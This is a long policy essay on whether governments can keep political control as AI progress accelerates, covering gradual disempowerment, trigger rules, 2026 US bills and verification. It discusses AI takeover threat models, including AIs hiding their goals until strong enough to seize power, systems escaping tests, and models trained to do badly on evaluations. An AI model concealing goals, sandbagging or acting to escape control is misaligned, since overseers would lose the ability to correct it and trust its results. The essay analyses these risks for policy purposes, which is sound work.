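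Even constitutions often don't last for decades. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton studied national constitutions since 1789 and put their expected lifespan at 19 years. About one in five reaches the age of 50. Constitutions tend to last longer if many groups helped write them, if they are detailed, and if they are reasonably easy to amend, though the US Constitution has lasted despite being short and very hard to amend. Many constitutions ended in coups and wars, so the findings may not apply to AI laws. But they suggest that a law is more likely to fail than to last if nobody can update its technical thresholds.

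Suppose an AI rule has a 4% chance of repeal each year, which is close to the average for constitutions. Its chance of surviving 30 years is 0.96³⁰, or about 29%. If legislators take three years on average to replace a repealed rule, the country will spend about three of the 30 years without one. That may be tolerable for a rule about chatbots that give bad advice, but it is much worse for a rule that prevents a catastrophe that could happen in any year.

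Civilian control of US nuclear weapons has lasted almost 80 years, longer than the rules that first established it. Congress rewrote the Atomic Energy Act in 1954 and abolished the civilian Atomic Energy Commission in 1974. Nuclear weapons are easier to keep under control than AI, because few people handle them and banks and hospitals don't need them for their daily work.

### Who can dismiss the regulators?

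Legislators sometimes try to protect a policy from the next election by giving it to an independent agency. Congress gave FTC commissioners seven-year terms and allowed the president to dismiss them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners without alleging any of these. The Supreme Court sided with him 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) and overruled a 1935 precedent. In 2020 the Court had already struck down similar protection for the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

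The president can probably now fire members of dozens of other agencies at will too, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). But the Court upheld Federal Reserve governors' protection from such removal on the same day, citing the central bank's "distinct historical tradition".

The FTC is investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. A president who wanted to end that investigation, or aim it at a company he disliked, could now dismiss commissioners who refused. Congress probably can't protect the head of a new AI regulator from dismissal either. It could require a quorum, or a supermajority for important decisions, but the Congressional Research Service warns that such requirements could slow an agency or stop it from acting. Congress could also take back some of the agencies' powers. Justice Gorsuch, who voted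 with the majority, expects a president would veto this, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers.

The Supreme Court defended its decision on grounds of accountability, since officials answer to the president, who answers to voters. On that view, the ruling strengthens political control because voters who dislike an agency's AI policy can change it by electing a different president. But the ruling also makes any AI policy less durable. That tradeoff is reasonable when the next president can repair the last one's mistakes, but dangerous if a president can make an irreversible mistake within a single four-year term.

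### Lobbying and dependence

Lawmakers can also weaken a law without repealing it. In May 2018, less than eight years after passing the Dodd–Frank Act, Congress raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically face the act's stricter standards from $50 billion to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had asked Congress for a higher threshold, grew to about $209 billion in assets and collapsed in March 2023. The bank's managers and supervisors also made serious mistakes, so the old standards might not have saved it. But the case still shows that a regulated industry can keep lobbying to loosen a law long after the public has stopped thinking about the crisis that led to it.

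AI companies will have the same incentive, and they may have an extra advantage if the government can't function without their products. A regulator would find it harder to threaten to shut down a system that pays pensions and schedules surgeries than one few people use, because the shutdown would hurt the public at least as much as the company.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed argument about such dependence. It argues that people could permanently lose their influence over society step by step, even if no AI system ever rebels and AI's abilities never improve suddenly.

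People steer economies and governments deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people in order to function. In the United States, consumers account for about 70% of spending in the economy, and about 60% of national output has gone to workers for over a century. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may do more than voting to keep institutions serving people, and that we overlook it because it has never been absent.

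States need their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even dictators need police officers who will follow orders. "Rentier states", which get most of their income from sources such as oil, need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them.

AI could weaken the ties between governments and their citizens. If AI does most of the work, governments will raise most of their revenue from AI profits and will have less reason to care whether citizens are educated or productive. Surveillance systems and autonomous weapons could replace police and soldiers who might refuse an order or let a revolt succeed. If AI also drafts and interprets the law, citizens may be unable to understand or challenge it without AI's help.

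Competition then pushes companies and countries to hand more control to AI. A company that insists on close human oversight may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps people in charge of its defense may fall behind a rival. Kulveit and colleagues expect those who resist to lose their place to those who hand over more. Rivalry is already having this accelerating effect at the Pentagon, which is rushing to adopt new models.

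Solving the problem in one area can make it worse in another. If AI takes most jobs, for example, the government could tax AI companies and pay everyone a basic income. People could still buy what they need, but they would depend for their income on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

In the milder outcome, people could be richer and safer than today and still hold elections. Politicians would ask AI which laws to pass, how to word them and what the existing law means, and voters' preferences would have little effect on the result. In the extreme outcome, people would no longer be able to get food, land or energy. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

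The history of oil states only partly supports this argument. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it still is one. Oil money may be more likely to prevent democracy from arising than to destroy it. The argument is also weakened by the fact that democracies spend heavily on retired people, partly because they vote, even though most of them no longer work or serve in the army. But both cases are limited evidence, because no country has yet had a government that needs hardly anyone. Norway still needed its workers, and governments need pensioners' children.

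### Could people respond as the problems appear?

One of Tom Davidson's objections in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, is that a gradual process leaves time to respond. People will understand the problem much better once it begins, and they will have powerful AI to help them solve it. If everybody is losing control, presidents and chief executives are too, and they have every reason to stop it. He asks how the few dozen people who run the leading countries and AI companies could fail to coordinate when truthful AI advisers could warn them of what was coming.

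One of the paper's authors replies that leaders might foresee the loss of human control and accept it anyway. A leader might agree to let AI take over in a hundred years in exchange for being rich and powerful until then. Leaders who refused could lose out to those who accepted. Even if they all wanted to cooperate, they would have to agree on how to divide the gains, and that kind of dispute kept governments from repairing their budgets.

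Jan Kulveit adds that people at the top often serve an institution more than they command it. British officials still collect customs duties in the king's name. In the thirteenth century the king had a large say in these duties and could spend the money, but today he has neither power. Another reader objects that kings didn't lose power so peacefully. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, and James II lost his throne. If AI's rise followed that pattern, it would look more like a violent takeover than a gradual one.

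Governments don't reliably respond to slow problems either. They signed a United Nations convention on climate change in 1992, and the world's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since then. They did much better with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, agreeing on limits two years after scientists reported the ozone hole in 1985. Few companies made those chemicals, and substitutes were feasible. Frontier AI also comes from a few companies, but it has no cheap substitute.

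Davidson also doubts the economic part of the argument. People will lose their wages, but some will own the companies, land and computers, so the income from AI will still go to people. If AI systems somehow earned money of their own, governments could tax it. Kulveit answers that ownership is only as secure as the state that enforces it. Another reply is that people who lose their savings today can go back to work, but they would have nothing left if their work had no value.

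Davidson then tried to make the best case for the other side. He imagined about twenty frontier developers and several rival groups of countries. In his scenario, customers prefer AI that flatters them, so companies gradually stop offering AI that gives unwelcome warnings. People come to believe that handing more control to AI is right, and they treat anyone who disagrees as an enemy. Davidson found this case more convincing than he had expected. He still guessed that the world was ten times more likely to suffer extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI than AI was to disempower everyone if developers solved the technical problem of alignment.

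This disagreement matters less for political control than it seems to. Davidson accepts that most people could lose their economic and political influence, and mainly doubts that the last few owners and officials would lose theirs. If those few don't answer to voters or courts, political control has ended whether or not they keep their influence.

### Is it bad to hand decisions to well-aligned AI?

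Davidson objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat every transfer of decisions to AI as a loss. He argues that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, that AI that shared their goals might govern much better, and that refusing its help could be a grave mistake. He compares leaving decisions to humans in such a world to letting a ten-year-old make big ones.

Kulveit replies that someone has to say whom the AI is aligned to. If a government's AI serves the state as an institution, the people nominally in charge will end up approving whatever it recommends. If it serves the president personally, it could turn a republic into a dictatorship. Davidson thinks that giving every citizen an AI that represents their political interests would fix many of the problems with oversight. That could help, but citizens would have to trust the companies that built those AIs.

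Democracies already delegate important decisions to experts. Many parliaments let a central bank set interest rates but keep the power to rewrite its mandate. Delegating decisions to AI could also be compatible with political control if voters can find out how well it is deciding and take the authority back. A permanent transfer would not be compatible, even if the AI decided well at first, because nobody could correct the arrangement if the AI's goals later turned out to be wrong. The drawback of keeping political control is that people will sometimes overrule an AI that was right.

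### Would AI take over suddenly?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, doubts the more commonly feared scenario, in which a single AI or a united group of AIs hides its real goals while weak and seizes power once strong enough.

He argues that power is usually spread out. Some countries and companies are far stronger than others, but a single one rarely holds more than 80% of all power. Competing developers will train AI systems with different goals, and even copies of the same system may not automatically work together. If AI systems get better at cooperating only gradually, people will have a chance to see the danger and pull back.

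Barnett also thinks an AI that could win a war might still prefer to trade. Suppose a group of AI systems has a 70% chance of winning, and the war would destroy 20% of everything. Fighting would give them, on average, 56% of what exists now (0.7 × 0.8). If they could expect more than that by working within the law, they would be better off keeping the peace. He therefore suggests giving AI systems legal rights, so that they have less reason to revolt.

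Critics have answered that peace may not last. An AI system may gain more by acting while it still has an advantage if developers are about to replace it or governments are likely to confiscate what it earns. Losses on Earth might also look trivial to an AI that hoped to spread into space. Humans share the planet with many other species but hold most of the power, so a large gap in ability may matter more than the usual balance between countries.

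Barnett has guessed that there is about a 10% chance of a catastrophic AI takeover within 50 years. He thinks it more likely that AI systems will compete and compromise under laws that evolved from ours, and that people will keep their property and many rights but may become relatively powerless. He is content to leave later problems to smarter descendants. If he is right, a violent takeover is less of a worry, but humans could still gradually lose control in the peaceful future he describes.

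### A small group that needs nobody's help

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders, and those people can refuse. A coup by Soviet officials in August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. In the interview *Tom Davidson* (2026), Davidson told Gultasli that AI could remove this protection. Soldiers are required to refuse illegal orders, and officials can delay orders that look doubtful, but developers could build AI that obeys every order. A president might use it to replace much of the civil service, or a chief executive might use millions of AI systems to seek political power.

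Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1% chance of refusing to take part or exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody refuses or exposes it is about 0.004%. If the plot needs only 20 people and a large number of obedient AI systems, the chance is 82%. Real soldiers and officials watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but conspirators would still benefit from needing fewer people.

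Chan and colleagues describe other ways to escape existing checks. A company with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade important officials. A country could turn a small military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who feared this might attack first. Other companies and countries may soon get similar systems, which could limit the danger. AI may also become superhuman in a few fields long before it is superhuman in general, which would leave more time. However, Davidson points out that a company may prefer to keep its best model for its own research.

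A small group might also gain power without a coup. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) describes an extreme scenario in which AI and robots do the work and fight the wars, so the rich and powerful no longer need the rest of the population. They then have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and little reason to pay for a basic income. In this scenario, the public could lose political control even while AI remained fully under technical control. Carvalho treats this as a low-probability risk. The powerful may care about other people, and they may still need popular support against one another.

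Rules meant to control AI could also help someone concentrate power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power to slow AI research would let a government restrain every company except a favored one. This is a good reason to let courts and legislators review such a power, even though review takes time.

### A state that is too strong or too weak

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, worries that AI could upset the balance between state and society in either direction. *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* (Bullock, Hammond and Krier, 2025) borrows Acemoglu and Robinson's idea of a "narrow corridor". On this view, freedom needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and protect people's rights, and a society strong enough to stop the state from taking those rights away.

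New technology keeps shifting this balance. Factories brought workers together and made it easier for them to organize, and democracies responded with social security and collective bargaining. Bullock and colleagues expect AI to require similar changes. AI could let a government monitor people in far more detail than it can today. But if powerful AI spreads widely, individuals and private groups could overwhelm the state.

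Hammond's *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) explores the second possibility through a scenario in which the US government hardly changes. AI-assisted lawsuits flood the courts, so people turn to private AI judges. AI accountants make taxes harder to audit, and regulators can't keep track of a booming economy. Richer neighborhoods buy their own security and schools. By the 2040s, the private owners of computing infrastructure decide who may run powerful AI. When engineers in a private city finish a superintelligent system, nobody has the authority to stop them. Hammond concludes that the order of events matters, because earlier and less dangerous AI could destroy the institutions people need to deal with later AI.

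His example of how this might start is ride-hailing. In New York, taxis' share of trips fell from about 90% to 10% in five years, as apps such as Uber replaced the city's rules with their own ratings and monitoring. The city had lost much of its control over the market, but in 2018 it regained some by capping the number of vehicles working for these apps and setting minimum pay for their drivers. It could do this because the cars used its streets and the drivers needed its licenses. A city has much less power over an AI company whose computers are in another country.

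Kulveit and colleagues fear that states could stop needing their citizens. Hammond also fears that citizens could come to rely on private services instead of the state. Those services could be better than public ones, and dissatisfied customers could often leave. But customers can't vote out a security company's owners, and people who can't afford the service have no influence over it.

### What could an election still reverse?

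Control could end in several ways, which differ in their early signs and in how much voters could still do about them.

| | Possible early signs | What an election could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden takeover by AI | Systems hide their actions or escape from tests | Prevent it, but probably not undo it |
| Seizure of power by a small group | A few people have secret access to the best AI, and it obeys them without legal limits | Remove them, until they control the security forces or the election |
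| Gradual disempowerment | Officials approve AI decisions unread, and fewer people can do the work themselves | Reverse it, at a growing cost |
| Retreat of the state | Private courts, police and schools replace public ones | Rebuild public services, if people are willing to pay |

Early signs of a sudden takeover could be dramatic and still mislead people. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, caused public alarm without ending political control. If developers fix each such failure, people may get used to them. A takeover that lasted a few weeks would be over long before the next election, so voters would need to have already elected a government that had prepared for it.

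A gradual loss of control might produce no newsworthy incident. In a 2023 survey that Carvalho cites, 62% of respondents expected AI to have a major impact on the workforce within twenty years, but only 28% expected the same for their own job. People may similarly agree that AI is taking over government decisions without noticing it at their local benefits office.

Suppose that office employs 1,000 caseworkers when it starts letting AI decide claims, then loses 10% of its remaining caseworkers each year and replaces none of them. A government elected two years later would still have 810 caseworkers if it wanted to give the decisions back to people. After ten years it would have 349, and after twenty years 122. The law might be as easy to change as before, but the government would first have to train hundreds of people in work that hardly anyone still knew how to do. If AI also did the training,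 voters could not easily tell whether the new staff were deciding independently.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking signs such as the share of major company decisions that AI mostly makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and whether laws are becoming too complex for people to understand. Some of these could rise for harmless reasons, since laws were growing more complex long before AI. A more direct measure would be how long an office could keep working without its AI. If that time fell from a year to a day between two elections, voters would have lost much of their power to reverse the change, even if nobody had repealed any rules.

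## Can governments be made faster, or AI progress slower?

Voters can't reverse a change that becomes permanent before the government acts. A government can shorten its response time, *R*, by learning of problems earlier or deciding in advance how to respond. It can also lengthen *T*, the time until something irreversible happens, by slowing AI development or making society better at recovering from harm. Most of the bills and plans of 2026 combine several of these methods.

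### Notice sooner

Developers mostly decide for themselves what to publish about AI's role in their research. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, want governments to consider requiring standard reports. Companies would tell officials and outside auditors what fraction of research contributions comes from AI, how quickly their algorithms are improving, and how they decide to give AI systems more of the work. They would also report how much of their research spending goes to people, to experiments and to AI systems that do research, because economists need those figures to estimate *r*, the returns to research effort.

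*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics and suggests that governments collect some of them confidentially, perhaps as industry-wide totals. One metric is the capital share of research spending. A company that spends $2 billion on researchers and $3 billion on computing has a capital share of 60%. A jump to 90% could mean that machines are replacing people or that experiments have become more expensive, so the paper recommends using the metrics in combination. Industry totals would protect trade secrets but could hide the company that matters most. If four companies progress at their normal pace and a fifth at three times its normal pace, the average is only 1.4 times the normal pace.

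Many AI rules start to apply when a company releases a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Joe Kwon and Stephen Casper, 2026) examines how US and EU rules treat models that a company uses only internally. It finds that the rules often don't make clear whether they cover such models, that a company may assess a model once and then keep changing it, and that regulators may not know enough to ask the right questions. California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to summarize for the state their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the developers largely choose what to measure.

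Someone also has to check the reports. Chan and colleagues suggest that outside evaluators either test models before companies use them internally or work inside the company, as resident inspectors do at US nuclear plants. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked the Senate for mandatory, independent audits that cover internal as well as public use. The proposed SAFE AI Act would also make companies report safety incidents (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), so officials wouldn't have to rely on a company's blog post to learn of incidents like the Hugging Face break-in.

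The main weakness of these proposals is that few people outside the companies can do the checking. The US government's AI testing center has about $10 million a year, while the Food and Drug Administration spends $2.1 billion on overseeing drugs (Karen Kornbluh, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, 2026). Private auditors could do this work, but someone has to pay them. Anthropic has circulated a draft law in Congress that would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator hoping to be rehired might still be lenient.

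### Decide in advance

Early warning achieves little if legislators then need two years to agree on a response. They can avoid this delay by agreeing in advance on a trigger rule, which takes effect when a specified measurement or event occurs.

The United States has used an automatic trigger to extend unemployment benefits since 1970. People who have run out of regular benefits get extra weeks when their state's unemployment rate passes a set level and is at least 20% higher than in the same period of the previous two years. After the 2008 crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that it no longer met the 20% condition. Many states were about to lose the extra weeks while jobs were still scarce, and Congress had to change the formula in December 2010. A trigger based on the pace of AI progress could fail in the same way. If it compared each year with the two before, a lasting doubling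 of the pace would soon count as normal. Anthropic's threshold avoids this by using a fixed baseline from before AI contributed much to research.

A rule's trigger matters as much as its formula. Anthropic's draft law would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Evaluators who found such a risk would have 72 hours to report it. But a sharp acceleration of AI research would meet neither condition until serious harm was imminent, so this trigger would come too late for an intelligence explosion. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than it is today.

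Legislators can also leave the details to experts and set a deadline. Senator Mark Kelly's framework would give US agencies six months to define levels of AI hazard and the safeguards for each, much as health officials do for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. Kornbluh, a former US ambassador to the OECD, adds that the law should contain default rules that apply if an agency misses its deadline.

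Her model is a 1984 law on hazardous waste. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to set treatment standards for hundreds of wastes, the last of them by May 1990. If the agency missed that date, companies could no longer put any wastes that still lacked standards in landfills. Companies therefore had reason to want the standards on time, and the agency finished the last set on the day it was due. A federal court struck down parts of that last set two years later, so the deadline may have made the agency rush.

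A legislature can still change a default before it takes effect. The EU, for example, postponed its requirements for high-risk AI six days before they would have applied automatically. If a default is too harsh to be credible, the legislature may just postpone it.

Kornbluh also wants private citizens and state attorneys general to be able to sue companies that break the rules. This would help if a president, who can now dismiss most regulators at will, told them not to enforce the law.

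Dickinson and Frazier think legislators are far more likely to err by rushing than by waiting. They point out that SB 1047 and the RAISE Act relied on thresholds of computing power, which more and more models will cross as computing gets cheaper. If legislators insist on acting, they recommend "sunset clauses", under which a law expires unless someone shows that it works, and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the government can enforce it. But they doubt that politicians will write such careful laws, because voters reward visible action. A trigger rule is similar to a sunrise clause, since it imposes no limits until the danger appears. This partly answers their objection to rushing, but someone still has to choose the measurement that triggers the limits years before it matters.

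### One trigger rule, from measurement to limit

Suppose Congress passes the following law, which is invented but resembles current proposals. Every month, each frontier developer measures how much its best model, released or not, has improved over the past three months. The regulator supplies secret tests, and an auditor inside the company confirms which model was tested. If a company's pace of improvement is at least twice its 2024 average for two months in a row, a limit takes effect 14 days later. Under the limit, every frontier developer must wait 60 days after finishing a new model before using it for AI research. The limit lapses after six months unless Congress renews it. Companies can challenge the limit in court, but it applies in the meantime.

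If a company's pace suddenly doubles, the three-month measurement shows the full effect after three months and confirms it a month later. The limit takes effect four and a half months after the change. METR's assessment of Anthropic came out 13 months after the pace increased, and California took 23 months to go from a first bill to a law in effect. Without the trigger, a similar sequence would take 36 months altogether. In the worked example of accelerating progress, where AI does all the research, four and a half months would produce roughly five months' worth of progress at the starting pace, while 36 months would go far beyond the point where the model breaks down.

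The measurement could be wrong. Suppose a company's true pace is 1.5 times its baseline, and each reading is about as uncertain as METR's estimate for Anthropic, which had an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. A reading would wrongly reach 2 about 4% of the time. If errors were independent from month to month, a rule that needed one such reading would be triggered by mistake in about 36% of years. Requiring two in a row reduces this to about 1%, while a company whose true pace was 2.5 would still trigger the rule at the first opportunity 84% of the time. In practice, errors would often repeat because the same tests and models appear every month, so a different kind of evidence, such as the share of research that AI completes, would be a better check than a second reading.

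The acceptable number of false alarms depends on how much harm they do. A regulator who thinks that missing an intelligence explosion would be 20 times as bad as six months of unnecessary limits should impose the limits once the probability of an explosion exceeds about 5%.

Companies could also game the rule. They could keep their best model out of the tests or train it to do badly on them, and the auditor would need access to computer logs to notice. They could leave reports unfinished, so the law should treat a missing report as a reading above the threshold. Or they could finish several improvements while the limit was in force and put them all to use the day it lapsed. The rule would still have delayed those improvements, but Congress would have to watch for a sudden jump afterwards.

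### Limits in the 2026 bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main federal proposals. None of them would override stronger state laws.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Government evaluators inside companies | Independent organizations | Independent organizations |
| Federal power over releases | Can block unacceptably dangerous models | Has to approve each advanced model | Can block dangerous models |
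| Limits on the pace of AI progress | Yes | No | No |

The SAFE AI Act would let the government's testing center require companies to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they put into development, such as computing power. The center could also require set levels of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues say it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. They think the Act's biggest problem is the 18-month wait before most measures start, though the Commerce Secretary would be able to issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

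If governments limited capability gains to 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a company gaining 29 points a year would use up its allowance in about six months. Such a limit would be hard to apply, because companies can't know exactly how capable a model will be until they have trained it, and they would have a reason to make it look less capable. Computing power is easier to measure, but a limit on it weakens as software improves. If software becomes three times as efficient every year, a company with a fixed amount of computing power can do three times as much with it after a year.

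Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a waiting period before a company can use a new model to improve the next one. Michael Parekh's *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (2026) reports that Amodei proposes a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. The table shows the most that such a wait could add to the time between models. The actual delay could be shorter because older models could continue the research in the meantime.

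| Time between models without a wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 16% longer | 67% longer | Twice as long |
| 30 days | 47% longer | 3 times as long | 4 times as long |

A waiting period therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when governments most need the time. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period would make little difference at today's pace.

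In early December 2026 the California senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, which would combine a waiting period with a cap on the share of its computing power that a company can use for AI research. Both would start in April 2027, but the bill leaves the numbers blank. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* and have advised one of its sponsors. On an optimistic view, they think it could gain about a year. They also list ways companies could get around it. The bill does not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ calculations, and software may have improved enough for companies to do their research with models below that threshold. Companies could also choose the counting method that made their research look smallest, or let start-ups do the research and then buy the results.

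Independent checks of companies' figures under SB 27 would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap. Fines could reach $1 million a day or a percentage of revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. A year of daily $1 million fines would come to about 0.02% of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion valuation when it went public.

### Bans and off switches

Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. Their current bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) argues that the bill would apply to existing systems.

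A narrower ban has a similar problem. AI already writes most of Anthropic's code, so forbidding AI to contribute to AI research would stop much of what developers do now. If the law forbade only research without human involvement, developers could easily comply by having an employee click "approve". A workable ban would have to specify which decisions people must make and how much time and information they need.

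Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran have made a less drastic proposal. As Kornbluh describes it, the biggest developers would need a working off switch for each of their strongest models. An expert report for Governor Newsom goes further and would require developers to prove that the switch works and allow the state to order a shutdown. An off switch would be useful in an emergency, and companies could test it regularly, but it can't retrieve a model that thieves have copied or the company has published. Officials may also be afraid to use it if hospitals and banks rely on the model. Chan and colleagues suggest pausing particular research work in a data center while other services continue, which would do less harm.

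Time limits could make these powers harder to abuse, but only if ending a power is easier than keeping it. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979. It was still in force more than 45 years later because presidents can renew emergencies by themselves. An emergency power over AI would be safer if it applied to all developers, required published reasons, and ended unless Congress voted to extend it. Congress would need time to vote, but it could do so after the restrictions on developers had taken effect.

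### Lost benefits and rivals who don't slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) supports slowing AI even though he expects it to cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows the harm a delay can do. If slowing AI by six months delayed treatments that would save a million people a year, 500,000 people would die as a result. The slowdown would save the same number on average if it also lowered by 1 in 16,000 the chance of a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people.

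Only people who think such a catastrophe is plausible will find this an easy choice. The calculation also favors the slowdown by assuming that companies and governments use the six months to reduce the risk. But it may overstate the harm of waiting, since clinical trials take years and a delay in AI may not delay treatments by the same amount.

The objection that rivals would catch up is harder to answer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a complete pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He wants democracies to slow down while limiting chip exports to China and working with it on safety. How much they can slow down depends on the size of their lead. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that open models, the best of which are Chinese, are about four months behind the best closed ones. If the leaders halved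 their pace and the followers kept theirs, the followers would catch up in eight months. They might take longer, because they learn partly by copying the leaders.

Amodei's company is also one of the leaders, and a law that slows everyone equally would help it stay ahead. But developers who are behind have the opposite interest, so companies' opinions are weak evidence of whether the policy is good.

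### A long slowdown and how to verify it

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026) sets out a lasting slowdown in AI progress. Larsen, Dean and colleagues wrote it at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies fast AI progress. Lifland and Halstead, who helped write it, see bills like SB 27 as a way to gain time for such a plan. An agreement lasting that long would have to include China, and each side would need evidence that the other was complying.

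Large-scale AI development is easier to monitor than most computer work because it needs thousands of specialized chips. Few companies can make them, and large data centers use so much electricity that they are hard to hide. Inspectors could compare the number of chips sold with the number they find. Finding out what the chips are doing is much harder. The same chips could be answering customers' questions or running AI systems that do research, and governments would not want foreign inspectors to read their countries' data.

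*Verifying international agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside the chips, monitoring devices attached to them, and protection for whistleblowers. Several imperfect checks can be effective together. A violation with a 40% chance of escaping each of three independent checks has about a 6% chance of escaping all of them. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test most of this technology, so a government that wants a verified agreement in 2028 would have to fund the work now.

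Verification also gets harder as software improves, because a violator then needs fewer chips to reach a dangerous level. A long slowdown would therefore have to restrict some research into more efficient software, which scientists can do on small computers or on paper. The need to restrict such research seems to be the weakest point of a long slowdown. Even so, an agreement that gained only a few years could be worth having, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty was.

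Chan and colleagues recommend war games to prepare for an intelligence explosion. The best published evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which players run governments and AI companies. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game. Races between players were destabilizing, and players often made international agreements but had trouble keeping them robust. These observations come from people who ran the game, and its designers decided how AI progresses in it, so they are better evidence about how people negotiate under pressure than about how much time a real government would have.

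### Using AI to speed up government

AI could help officials at every stage of a response. It could sort thousands of incident reports, compare draft laws with existing ones, estimate the costs of a rule, write guidance for companies and search their records for violations. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends building such tools early and removing bureaucratic obstacles to their use in government.

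AI might speed up lawmaking only modestly. Of the 63 months that the EU took to make its rules for general-purpose models enforceable, 24 were deliberate waiting periods. If a quarter of the other 39 months went into drafting and analysis, and AI did that work ten times as fast, the EU would have saved about nine months. The rest of those 39 months went into disagreements and formal procedure. AI might help negotiators find a compromise if they are willing to make one.

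AI can also create work for governments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Today anyone could use AI to produce millions of distinct, well-argued comments, and the agency would need AI to read them.

The greater danger is that officials approve what they can't check. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme used an automated method to estimate whether people had been overpaid benefits, and it unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of them. The government continued the scheme for about four years before dropping it and promising to refund A$721 million. Any official could have understood the software, but with an advanced AI system, officials might not be able to find the mistake even if they looked.

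An essay from ARI recommends that AI systems explain their advice to an official, who would have to approve any high-stakes decision. This is sensible, but approval means little if the official has 200 cases a day, which leaves under two and a half minutes for each in an eight-hour day. An agency could test whether officials are really reviewing cases by secretly adding some with known errors. If officials caught only 5 of 50, the agency would know that they were no longer making the decisions. Chan and colleagues suggest giving AI tools to legislatures and citizens as well as to the executive, so that those who check the government can keep up with it.

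### Resilience instead of slowing AI

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather make society more resilient to harm than restrict who can build AI. In a resilient society, for example, hospitals can treat patients when their computers fail, software has fewer flaws, and health officials detect new viruses early. Resilience can make an otherwise irreversible event reversible, which gives even a slow government time to respond.

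This approach has several advantages over a slowdown. A country can adopt it without its rivals' consent and without giving up AI's benefits. It also protects against accidents and enemies that have nothing to do with AI, so the money isn't wasted if an intelligence explosion never comes. And it doesn't depend on predicting when AI will become dangerous. Governments have tended to neglect it, but companies have begun to ask for it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that included a national resilience strategy for computing power, biodefense and cybersecurity. The strategy could be right even though a developer has an obvious reason to prefer public spending to limits on its own research.

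Resilience is slow to build, though. Hospitals replace equipment over many years, and a country can't build a vaccine factory in a week. If AI progress accelerates sharply, new threats could arrive faster than the defenses against them. Resilience also offers little protection against a superintelligent system that is working against people, because such a system could look for any remaining weakness. A slowdown would give resilience time to develop, so the two policies support each other more than they compete.

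### What can't wait

Some people argue that governments should leave most of these problems to future AI because it will understand them better. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept this only for some problems. A problem can wait if it arises only after people have superintelligent AI that they can trust, and if no options disappear in the meantime. An example would be writing detailed safety rules for a technology that nobody has invented.

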